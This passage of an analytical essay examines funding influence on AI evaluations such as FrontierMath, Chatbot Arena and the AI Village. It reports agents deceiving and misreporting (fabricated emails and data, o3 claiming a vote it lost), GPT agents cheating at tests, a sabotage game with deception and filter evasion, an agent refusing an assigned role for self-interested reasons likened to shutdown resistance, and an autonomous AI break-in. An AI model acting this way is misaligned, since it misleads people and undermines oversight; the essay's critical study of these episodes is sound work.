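OpenAI could also have benefited without breaking its promise not to train on the problems. It could have tested many small experimental models on FrontierMath and kept the designs that scored best. This possibility also upset people who had seen FrontierMath as a warning system for dangerous progress and did not want to help a company speed up that progress. OpenAI would have learned much less if Epoch AI had kept the problems to itself and tested each finished model once. Neither Epoch AI's statement nor the LessWrong discussion contains evidence that OpenAI used the problems to choose designs.

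Some readers thought the project was worth it. One agreed that Epoch AI had made a mistake, but argued that telling the world how capable AI had become probably did more good than any acceleration of AI development did harm. Another did not object to OpenAI's funding or even its access to the solutions, but was angry that Epoch AI had concealed both from people who might otherwise have refused to take part.

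Epoch AI conceded most of this. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder and refused any agreement that kept such information from contributors. In its formal statement, Epoch AI added that the agreement did allow it to tell contributors that *an* AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms explain why contributors didn't learn the company's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling all of them that an AI company was involved.

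Epoch AI now publishes a list of its clients as well as its donors, and has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data. When it considers a new client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidizing its clients. It also discloses that it invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

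Epoch AI still works for developers. It lists two jobs for OpenAI in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer set of unsolved problems. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Donors have paid for some of the later work on FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving, for example, granted $70,000 in March 2025 to improve it.

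FrontierMath contributors who read Epoch AI's client list would have learned that OpenAI was paying, but not that it could see the answers. Epoch AI gives only a short title for each job, without the price or the terms of access, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

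## Which models are tested

Sage adds a model to the Village whenever a leading company releases a new frontier model. It doesn't define "leading" or "frontier", so it has some room to choose. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, joined in October 2025, but Tekofsky's list of the year's agents doesn't include Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 in May 2025.

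As of June 2026, Sage usually divided the agents between two chat rooms. According to Binksmith, #best was for the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-weight model, and #rest was for all the others. This let Sage watch the newest agents work without being distracted by weaker ones. Such distraction had been a serious problem. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 convinced the other agents that it had a list of 93 contacts, which didn't exist, and each of them lost more than eight hours as a result.

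The rooms also affect comparisons between companies. Under Sage's rule, an agent from xAI or Meta belongs in #rest no matter how capable it is, so it works mostly with older models. An agent from one of the three largest companies can start in #best and move down when its developer releases a better model, as apparently happened to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Sage has not followed the rule strictly. In March 2026, #best had three agents and no open-weight model, according to notes on AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5's profile suggests that it shared a room that summer with two other Anthropic agents, but only one each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. By November, AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* placed that agent in a general room, and some others were working in numbered rooms.

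### The lineup by developer

Tekofsky lists the 19 models that the Village hosted in 2025. The best count for 2026 is in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5*, which charts how often agents give one another instructions. The chart includes 38 agents from the autumn, more than the 27 that Kozobarich counted earlier in the year.

| Developer | Models in 2025 | Share | Agents in autumn 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
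| Anthropic | 7 | 37% | 14 | 37% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 42% | 12 | 32% |
| Google | 2 | 11% | 4 | 11% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 5% | 2 | 5% |
| Moonshot | 0 | 0% | 2 | 5% |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0% | 2 | 5% |
| xAI | 1 | 5% | 1 | 3% |
| Meta | 0 | 0% | 1 | 3% |

The two counts are not directly comparable because the 2025 list includes models that had already left. The chart also omits at least two agents that took part in the November census, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, but adding them hardly changes the shares.

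The Village has most of the year's important models. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) highlighted Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 in its review of the spring, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, SWE-1.7 and GLM-5.2 in July. Eight of these eleven are on the Village's chart, which lacks Mythos 5, the coding model SWE-1.7, and Qwen 3.6 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

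The Village covered 2025 less well. It included no models from Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot, although all three released major ones that year, and its only Chinese agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, joined near the end of the year.

Google has far fewer agents than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sage's rule favors companies that release new versions often, and Anthropic's 14 agents include six versions of Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5. But the number of agents understates Google's presence. By late November, AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* showed 2,038 active hours for that agent, about as many as Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 combined.

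### How quickly new models join

AI Digest's timeline of the Village shows when most of the 2025 agents joined. The next table compares some of those dates, and a few from the agents' own profiles, with the models' public release dates.

| Model | Released | Joined the Village | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 23 | 1 day |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 18 | 40 days |
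| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 18 | 13 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 18 | 11 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30 | 1 day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 19 | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | November 25 | 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9 | None |

Most of these models joined within a day of release. Grok 4 had the longest delay. Sage added no agents between late May and August 18, 2025, when Grok 4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 joined together at the start of a new goal, and Grok 4 had come out first of the three. Its delay is therefore weak evidence that Sage neglected xAI or that xAI made access difficult.

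Price doesn't explain why some developers' models are missing from the experiments, because the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most expensive. A charity that chose agents by price would have run fewer of them and more open-weight models.

Technical fit explains more of the choice of models. The agents of 2025 worked mainly from screenshots, and many leading Chinese models could then read only text. Sage later tried DeepSeek-V3.2 as its first text-only agent, and within a year it had six agents from three Chinese developers. Grok 4 had trouble with the Village's tools, but xAI returned in 2026 with Grok 4.5. Meta's one agent runs on Muse Spark 1.3. Willison quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis calling that model newly released in early September 2026.

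Alibaba's absence is harder to explain, because other testers could get access to its Qwen models. Android Developers' *Changelog* shows that a Google coding benchmark added two of them in July 2026, along with one model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Sage has not given a reason for leaving these companies out. It may not count them as leading developers, or may not have had time to add them.

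The lineup doesn't suggest that any developer got its models included by giving credits. If Anthropic had started giving Sage free use of its models in 2026, when the Village was expanding, one might expect its share of the agents to have grown, but it was 37% in both years. However, credits could pay for longer hours without adding agents, which a count of agents wouldn't show.

### Why agents leave

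The Village had only four places in its first two months, so each new agent replaced an old one. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* shows that GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o after less than two weeks. OpenAI's o4-mini joined on May 22, 2025, and Claude Opus 4 replaced it the next day.

As the Village grew, Sage could keep its older agents, and from then on agents left mainly because developers had shut down their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the original four, left on February 19, 2026, the date Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives for the model's retirement. Anthropic had announced the retirement almost four months earlier, which gave Sage enough time to run any last experiments.

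Developers therefore help decide which older models people can still study. Google was still offering Gemini 2.5 Pro 19 months after the model joined the Village. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception and kept it available to paying users. The Village has since run an agent based on it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research. A developer could use such exceptions to preserve a well-liked model while shutting down an embarrassing one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Its stated reasons for keeping Opus 3 were user demand, safety and uncertainty about the model's moral status.

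Claude Fable 5 joined the Village on June 9, 2026, the day it came out. Three days later, according to an October article in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The shutdown of these models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lasted 19 days, according to Azumo's *Sonnet 5, Claude Science, and Mythos Back Online* (2026).

Fable 5 had been checking the other agents' plans for a public showcase, and it missed about 12 working days, or 48 hours on the Village's schedule. That time would have cost about $370 at $7.70 per agent-hour, the rate implied by Sage's spending in June. Sage could afford that but couldn't buy access to the model. Mythos 5 isn't on the Village's chart, so only one agent seems to have been affected.

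The interruption did little damage to Sage's results because it ended less than a week before July 6, when Sage gave Fable 5 its four-month goal of running a profitable store. A shutdown a month later would have stopped the store from trading for almost three weeks, and a reader who didn't know about it might have blamed the agent for the lost sales.

Access restrictions can also delay a model's entry into an experiment. Azumo reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, with a wider release planned for mid-July, so a project outside the preview would have had to wait.

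### What free use would do to a fixed budget

Sage has not reported receiving credits, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the Village spends $10,000 a month at $7.70 per agent-hour and runs 15 agents, five of them from one developer, company A. The budget buys about 1,299 agent-hours. Each agent gets the same amount, so company A's five agents get 433 hours in total and the other ten get 866.

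Company A then makes all use of its models free. The effect depends on what Sage does next.

| Sage's choice | Company A's hours | Other agents' hours | Company A's share | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free use | 433 | 866 | 33% | $10,000 |
| Free use, with more hours for every agent | 649 | 1,299 | 33% | $10,000 |
| Free use, with company A's agents on 40-hour weeks | 866 | 866 | 50% | $6,700 |
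| Free use, with company A's agents running nonstop | 3,640 | 866 | 81% | $6,700 |

If Sage keeps all its agents on the same schedule, company A's models gain 216 hours a month and the comparison stays even. Rival models also get more time, because Sage spends the $3,300 it saves on them. If Sage instead keeps the money and runs company A's free agents nonstop, company A gains more than 3,200 hours and its share of the hours rises from a third to about four-fifths.

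Sage could end up with the situation in the last row without meaning to favor anyone. Because an extra hour would still cost $7.70 with a rival's agent but nothing with company A's, staff who wanted to repeat an experiment or try an odd idea would naturally use company A's models.

More hours could make company A look better or worse. Suppose that every company's agents do something alarming once per 1,000 hours on average. Sage would have about a 35% chance of seeing company A's agents do it at least once in 433 hours, and a 97% chance in 3,640 hours. The same applies to impressive successes. In a project that reports what agents *can* do, the company with the most hours will tend to have both the best and the worst stories.

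The real figures would differ because the $7.70 rate includes infrastructure, which a developer's credits probably wouldn't cover, and is an average over very different agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes 176 computer actions per active hour and Claude Fable 5.1 takes 28, and each action requires another request to a model. Prices per token also differ. If company A's models were the most expensive in the Village, free use would save Sage more than a third of its bill.

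### Unequal access on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have measured how unequal access affects rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a strength *s* for each model, so that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). It can therefore rank models that have never been compared directly.

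*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions took the same noisy test, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high. It can also raise the score by letting the company pick the version Arena's voters like best, perhaps because it writes longer or friendlier answers. That version is better at winning votes but may not be better at anything else.

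The companies also received different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from contests and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34% of a day's contests, ten times the highest rate for the nonprofit Allen AI.

To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained a model on mixtures that contained different amounts of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, a relative gain of 112%. This shows what a company could gain by training on such data, but not that any particular company did so.

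Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Removing models can make the ranking less reliable because the formula compares models partly through shared opponents.

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. They disclosed this. Their connection to Cohere is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't affect the number of contests each model took part in.

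Arena's operators disputed several of the claims in a public reply that The Decoder covered. They wrote that they ranked only the version each company released and tried to meet as many requests for private testing as they had capacity for. They also denied that submitting several versions automatically gives a company an advantage. Willison thought the reply missed the central problem, which was that companies could enter dozens of versions, keep the winner and hide the rest.

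LMArena did promise some changes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It would state openly that any provider could test several versions, and it would mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label its score provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. A company that tested ten or fewer would avoid the label. The new votes would correct for luck in the earlier ones, but a company could still choose the version that best suits Arena's voters.

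Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. In their reply, Arena's operators offered to add a label instead of limiting the number of private versions.

The Village is less exposed to these problems. Sage runs released models under their own names, and developers have no known way to withdraw a bad result. But Anthropic and OpenAI together have 26 of the 38 agents on the Village's chart, while xAI has one, so they have many more chances of a memorable success or failure.

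### Different help for different agents

Agents given the same number of hours can still get different amounts of help. Sage, for example, gives Gemini agents extra reminders to look up a button's exact coordinates before clicking it and to use only one tool per reply.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has had much more help than that. Sage's staff once repaired its computer and talked with it until it stopped describing itself as trapped. Later, when Gemini decided that a hostile intelligence was working against it, the staff asked the other agents to help and let them take over its computer, as AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes. This help probably made Gemini look more capable than it would have on its own. Sage seems to have helped it because it was struggling, not because Google made it, and such help tends to narrow the gaps between companies' models.

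Sage gave the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 a script for using Gmail, but it sometimes has to ask another agent to do tasks that require clicking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also couldn't post to the newsletter site Substack, and AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 posted GLM-5.2's articles for it. Working through typed commands isn't always a handicap, since DeepSeek-V3.2 won the Village's chess tournament by using Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player.

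Sage has published only one check on how much the setup matters, a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds. The original agent had been in the Village for two months when Sage added a second copy in the Claude Code scaffold in January 2026. Binksmith judged the two about equally competent. But AI Digest's AI-written profile, *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, describes "systematically different behavior patterns". In a contest to find breaking news, for example, the second copy wrote scripts that collected more than 400,000 items from the US government's official journal.

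| | Village scaffold | Claude Code scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | November 2025 to December 2026 | January to March 2026 |
| Active hours | 1,643 | 193 |
| Computer actions per hour | 117 | 32 |
| Chat messages per hour | 6 | 11 |

These rates don't show that the second copy did less work, since one typed command can replace dozens of clicks. The rates also cover different periods, in which the agents pursued different goals. Binksmith and the profile could both be right, because two agents can be equally competent and still behave differently.

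Other differences make the trial hard to interpret. The second copy started without the first one's memories. GitHub, a site for sharing code, hid the second copy's contributions from the other agents, and Google's sign-in page blocked it for long periods. Sage would probably have noticed within four months if Claude Code had made Opus 4.5 twice as capable, but these differences could easily have hidden a 20% improvement.

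A comparison between companies would need several fresh copies of each model, all given the same goal, with some running in the Village's scaffold and others in the developer's own coding tool. Testing one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with five copies of each model in each setup, would require 30 agents. Running them for a 20-hour week would take 600 agent-hours and cost about $4,600 at the June rate.

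## How the agents' behavior is described

Even if every model got the same hours and the same scaffold, someone would still have to choose how to describe its behavior. When an agent emails a stranger something untrue, one writer might call it an error, another a hallucination and a third a lie. Sage makes such choices in nearly every post about the Village, and they probably depend on whose approval Sage needs.

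If Sage wrote to please donors who fear AI, its posts would favor stories of deception and power-seeking, and would often call false statements lies. If it wrote to stay on good terms with a developer, it would describe that company's agents more gently than other agents that did the same things. Nobody has documented a developer's gift to Sage, so it isn't obvious which company to check, but Anthropic is the best candidate because of its ties to Sage's donors and its large share of the agents. If Sage mainly needed an audience, it would write about funny failures and memorable characters, whichever company made the agents.

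Sage has some reason to want an audience. In its 2025 appeal, AI Digest told prospective donors that it had 15,000 mailing-list subscribers, 1.6 million Twitter impressions in a year and roughly a million views on Reddit. These explanations overlap, though, because a story about a scheming agent can both worry donors and entertain other readers.

### The false emails

In the autumn of 2025, Claude agents gave Sage its most awkward story. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky traced how four of them came to put falsehoods in most of their roughly 300 emails. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, turned it down in two replies. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. After dozens more emails, Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the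 tool globally.

Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in any Claude agent's reasoning, suggested "doublethink" as the most likely explanation, and declined to call the statements lies. On its blog, AI Village (2026), Sage nevertheless gave the post a subtitle harsher than the text, "Errors, hallucinations, and lies in the AI Village".

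OpenAI's o3 sent no emails, but Tekofsky guessed that any it sent would not have been very truthful. It often invented placeholder data and later treated the data as real. It also announced that it had won a leadership vote in which 9 of the 13 votes were against it. Tekofsky called its behavior "baby's-first-power-seeking", which, unlike "doublethink", implies a motive. That may be fair, since o3 kept putting itself in charge, but Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in its reasoning either.

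Gemini 2.5 Pro was named the most honest agent so far, partly for sending seven truthful emails. Seven emails are too few to compare with 300. When the Claude agents promoted a word game, their claims became false after about five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped emailing before the same could happen.

A writer trying to please worried donors would probably have used the word "lie" more freely, and a writer protecting Anthropic would not have opened with its agents. Tekofsky was milder still in an early 2026 interview, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, comparing the emails to a game of Telephone that the agents play with their own notes and saying, "They're not being dishonest, as far as I can tell." Tekofsky also explained that calling o3 manipulative meant only that it could come across that way to an observer.

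Sage soon had stronger evidence of deception. In November, Tekofsky had not noticed a single clear case. In the February 2026 review of the Village's first year, Tekofsky reported 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. The cases came from a search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, a rate of about one per 1,700 summaries.

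Tekofsky put the 64 cases of apparent lying at the end of the key findings, under a heading about false claims made without any stated intention to deceive. A charity eager to alarm its readers could have led with them. Tekofsky did not break the cases down by developer, so the Village's best count of apparent lying can't show which developer's agents did most of it.

Other researchers have described similar conduct more harshly, as deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents by giving them broken tools or asking them for files that weren't available. The agents frequently guessed, made up results or switched sources without saying so, and still gave confident answers. The researchers found such deception in all 11 agents.

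### Word counts and comic characters

*The AI Village in Numbers* is the only post that relies mainly on counts, and it does not count falsehoods. Tekofsky ran 12 agents' chat messages through two standard word lists that mark words as positive, negative or connected with a particular emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had become famous in the Village for publishing a plea for help, yet it used negative words barely more often than o3 and less often than Claude Opus 4.1, though its use of them peaked around the time of the plea. A word list can miss despair expressed in neutral words, but the counts suggest that the agent's distress was less constant than its reputation implies.

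Tekofsky also noticed that OpenAI's models led on measures of style, such as cheerfulness and vocabulary, while Anthropic's were better at getting things done. Tekofsky warned that this could be chance, because OpenAI had made 6 of the 12 models and would lead on any given three measures 12.5% of the time. That figure understates the probability of a chance result, since the post covers more than three measures. If there were six independent measures, OpenAI would lead on at least three about two-thirds of the time.

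Kozobarich and Horwitz, who are not affiliated with Sage, wrote the most unflattering description of one developer's models in the Village. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, they describe Google's agents as the Village's "resident tragedians" and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "martyred middle manager", but call the Claude agents diligent and cooperative. Both writers admit that the essay is far from rigorous.

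Some of the evidence Kozobarich and Horwitz present is more serious than their tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro once led the other agents in a week of debugging that produced a list of 26 supposed bugs. The Claude agents gradually came to believe that the computers were broken and stopped attempting some tasks. Kozobarich and Horwitz call such mistakes hallucinations and false beliefs, and note that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not known for false reporting.

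Summaries of a model's reasoning can also make it hard to tell whether the model is lying. In one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the leading agents in the chat while its displayed reasoning called them "smug bastards". Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model was summarizing Gemini's reasoning and adding its own personality, so the insult may not show that Gemini was concealing anything. Sage's search for stated intentions also used summaries, so some of the 64 cases could have the same flaw.

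*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares two charity fundraisers. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, a drop Tekofsky blames mainly on human viewers losing interest. Most of the post is comic sketches of model families. Tekofsky calls Anthropic's Sonnet a "marketing genius" and OpenAI's models "sleepers" and "social media washouts", and says Gemini has become a "fully-fledged conspiracy theorist".

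The evidence for the conspiracy theory was slight. Gemini 3.1 Pro had made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents in them were only talking to themselves. When it shortened its memory, it rewrote that sensible note as a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky explains this below the heading, so an attentive reader isn't misled, but people will remember the heading.

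The post describes Claude Opus more kindly than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents, which Tekofsky calls "an absolutely staggering amount of content". Kimi joined in the last days of the fundraiser and posted on message boards for agents. Tekofsky calls this "spamming", though the word surely fits Opus's comments better. However, Tekofsky also writes that Kimi picked up the habit from the rest of the group, which includes Opus.

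Humor helps explain which agents get attention. By late 2026, AI Digest's home page listed 23 posts about the Village. Five had a Gemini model in the title, one had Claude, and none had a GPT model, although Google made only 11% of the agents. In the interview, Tekofsky said the Geminis "tend to be the funniest ones". AI Digest writes about the Claude agents with affection instead, calling them "work horses" in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* and imagining Claude 3.7 Sonnet offering its visitors lemon cookies.

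### A sabotage game and the Hugging Face incident

In March 2026, Sage ran a game in which some agents had to deceive the others. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes how 12 agents built a role-playing game together while each secretly rolled a die every morning. An agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the role-playing game unnoticed. The others could call meetings to vote out a suspect.

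Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, both on their second try. Opus 4.6 got past the other agents' word filters by drawing an egg shape. Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 failed, and Haiku announced its plan in the group chat. Both winners were Anthropic models, but so were five of the six agents Tekofsky lists as having succeeded or failed. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled a 1, which an agent has about a 19% chance of doing in nine days of play.

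Tekofsky admits that the agents had unequal chances. The game also shows only what agents can do when told to deceive, which is weak evidence that they would deceive anyone unasked. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Tekofsky calls "paranoid", probably comes off worst. It accused GPT-5, which was innocent, after finding an "egg" in the blank spaces of a script, and all the other agents voted with it.

Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to be a saboteur, a role that required deceiving its teammates, because they might vote it out and it would lose its part in building the game. It called its refusal ethical. Tekofsky compared this to an AI that refuses to be turned off because it would then fail at its other goals. Sage later used the episode as an example of misalignment in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, under the heading "Goal Conflict Leads To Misalignment". That interpretation isn't absurd, because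 the agent put its own preference above an assigned role, but a worried donor might welcome such a dark reading.

Sage published that post after OpenAI's August 2026 report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a break-in that Fortune (2026) described as the first significant autonomous hack by AI. Sage searched the Village for episodes that shared features with the incident. It conceded that "hindsight is 20/20", and this method does make resemblances easy to find. But Sage also reported that agents given goals it considered impossible, such as reducing global poverty, had generally not turned to desperate measures, which weakened the comparison.

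The post contains Sage's bluntest comparison of developers. Sage writes that GPT agents have "blatantly cheated from the start", that Gemini agents "casually make up data", and that DeepSeek-V3.2 is the most misaligned model in the Village. It had not caught the Claude agents cheating. Sage gives two examples of GPT models cheating, one in a personality test and one in the word game Wordle. For DeepSeek, it cites the highest detected rate of duping other agents but doesn't state the rate.

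The text also leaves out the falsehoods in the Claude agents' emails. It mentions the emails only indirectly, when Sage writes that agents became skilled enough in autumn 2025 to contact people by themselves and that it later had to restrain them. Sage counted made-up data against Gemini, and the Claude agents had made up user numbers and testimonials. This weakens the reply Sage could make, that making false claims about a product is different from cheating at a task.

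This omission is the best evidence of a tilt toward Anthropic in the Village's posts. The ranking also fits the guess in *My pitch for the AI Village* that OpenAI's models might prove more manipulative than Claude. Part of the difference is probably real, since only the Claude agents refused to use Stockfish in the Village's chess tournament.

### How well the predictions fit

| Post | Main evidence | Words for false statements or cheating | Comes off worst |
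|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Village in Numbers*, September 2025 | Word counts for 12 agents | None | No one clearly |
| *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, November 2025 | About 300 emails, plus selected episodes | Error, hallucination, falsehood, possibly lie | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, February 2026 | Two observers' notes | Hallucination, false belief | Google |
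| *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, March 2026 | One game with 12 agents | Deception, hallucination | DeepSeek |
| *More capable AI, less money raised*, May 2026 | Two fundraisers and anecdotes | None | OpenAI and Google |
| *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, after August 2026 | Episodes matched to OpenAI's report | Cheating, duping, made-up data | OpenAI and DeepSeek |

The need for an audience seems to explain the tone of more posts than either kind of dependence does. Even when describing the false emails, Tekofsky promises "hilarious" examples. Another reader might fill in the last column differently, especially for the fundraiser.

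It is harder to rule out the influence of worried donors in the later posts. Judging by their titles, none of the first eight posts on AI Digest's list is mainly about deception, manipulation or misalignment, but five of the next fifteen are. Sage might have been moving toward its donors' interests. It might also have been responding to more capable agents and to a real break-in that people in the field were discussing.

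Favoritism toward Anthropic has the least support. The evidence for it is mostly the Hugging Face post and the contrast between Opus and Kimi, while the emails count against it. A separate complication, unrelated to gifts, is that AI models wrote some of the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the official story of the sabotage game on AI Digest's website, and the same model was one of the two successful saboteurs. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, written by a rival's model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes false claims gently, calling the agent likely to report a victory "a little early".

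### Lessons from research on apes

Many of these descriptions use words for human states of mind. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticize this habit in research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They don't discuss the Village, but most of their objections apply to it.

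"Lessons from a Chimp" compares the study of scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such successes without working out how often she would have produced an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange.

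After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field. Researchers whose grants depend on an exciting possibility can therefore lose their funding by showing that the possibility isn't real. Sage's donors might react differently to reassuring results. Kokotajlo has said he would value them, but Sage can't be sure that the other donors would.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and rarely specifies what would count as scheming. They also think the researchers doing this work belong to a close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon and may interpret ambiguous behavior in light of that expectation. One of their examples is a widely repeated story about a test run by METR, then part of another nonprofit. GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and falsely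 told the worker it was blind. Retellings often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

They recommend that researchers who report a striking example also report how often the behavior occurred and compare it with what happens under other instructions. They also recommend using words such as "deception" only when the system misleads someone while keeping an accurate record of the facts itself. By that standard, Opus 4.1's emails are a borderline case. Its memory contained the true answer from Heifer, but also a false claim from another agent that it may have treated as equally reliable.

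One researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers welcomed most of this but rejected the advice on mental language. The researcher argued that avoiding such language would make papers much harder for ordinary readers to understand and no more scientific. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. The researcher thought the comparison supported mental language, because a character can have beliefs and desires that the actor doesn't share, and people mostly deal with a model's character. Another reader pointed out that no one can define strategic deception without referring to what the deceiver believes.

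The researcher also thought controls were essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, but less important for testing a claim that a model *always* follows its rules, because one good counterexample would refute it. Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They answered that a single episode might be a fluke, so researchers should at least check that it happens again.

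The Village's existence proofs are therefore most useful against absolute claims. The emails refute the claim that Claude agents never make things up, but they aren't evidence that Claude agents do so more often than other agents. Tekofsky defends the use of mental language by arguing that psychology made progress before neuroscience could explain behavior, and that describing a model's character suggests hypotheses to test. That seems reasonable if Sage then tests them, for instance by checking whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro also blames the computer for its misclicks.

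### What medicine has found

Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsors affect conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who paid for them. It was published by Cochrane, an international network known for careful reviews of medical evidence. The table gives the rate of each outcome in industry-sponsored studies divided by the rate in other studies, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

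| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If half of the independent studies reached favorable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67% of the sponsored ones did. There was too little evidence on harms to show a difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, so these checks did not explain the gap.

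There are good reasons to doubt that these ratios apply to the Village. A drug company often designs the trial, chooses the rival treatment and owns the data. As far as anyone knows, AI developers do none of this for Sage. Sage's donors don't sell agents, and they don't all want the same result. It is also harder to say which results are favorable for an agent than for a drug. If an agent deceives its teammates, for example, the developer's engineers and lawyers might disagree about whether that result is good for the company.

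The ratio of 0.83 is more worrying for Sage because it concerns the interpretation of results. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, and Sage has far more freedom to interpret its observations than a drug trial does.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

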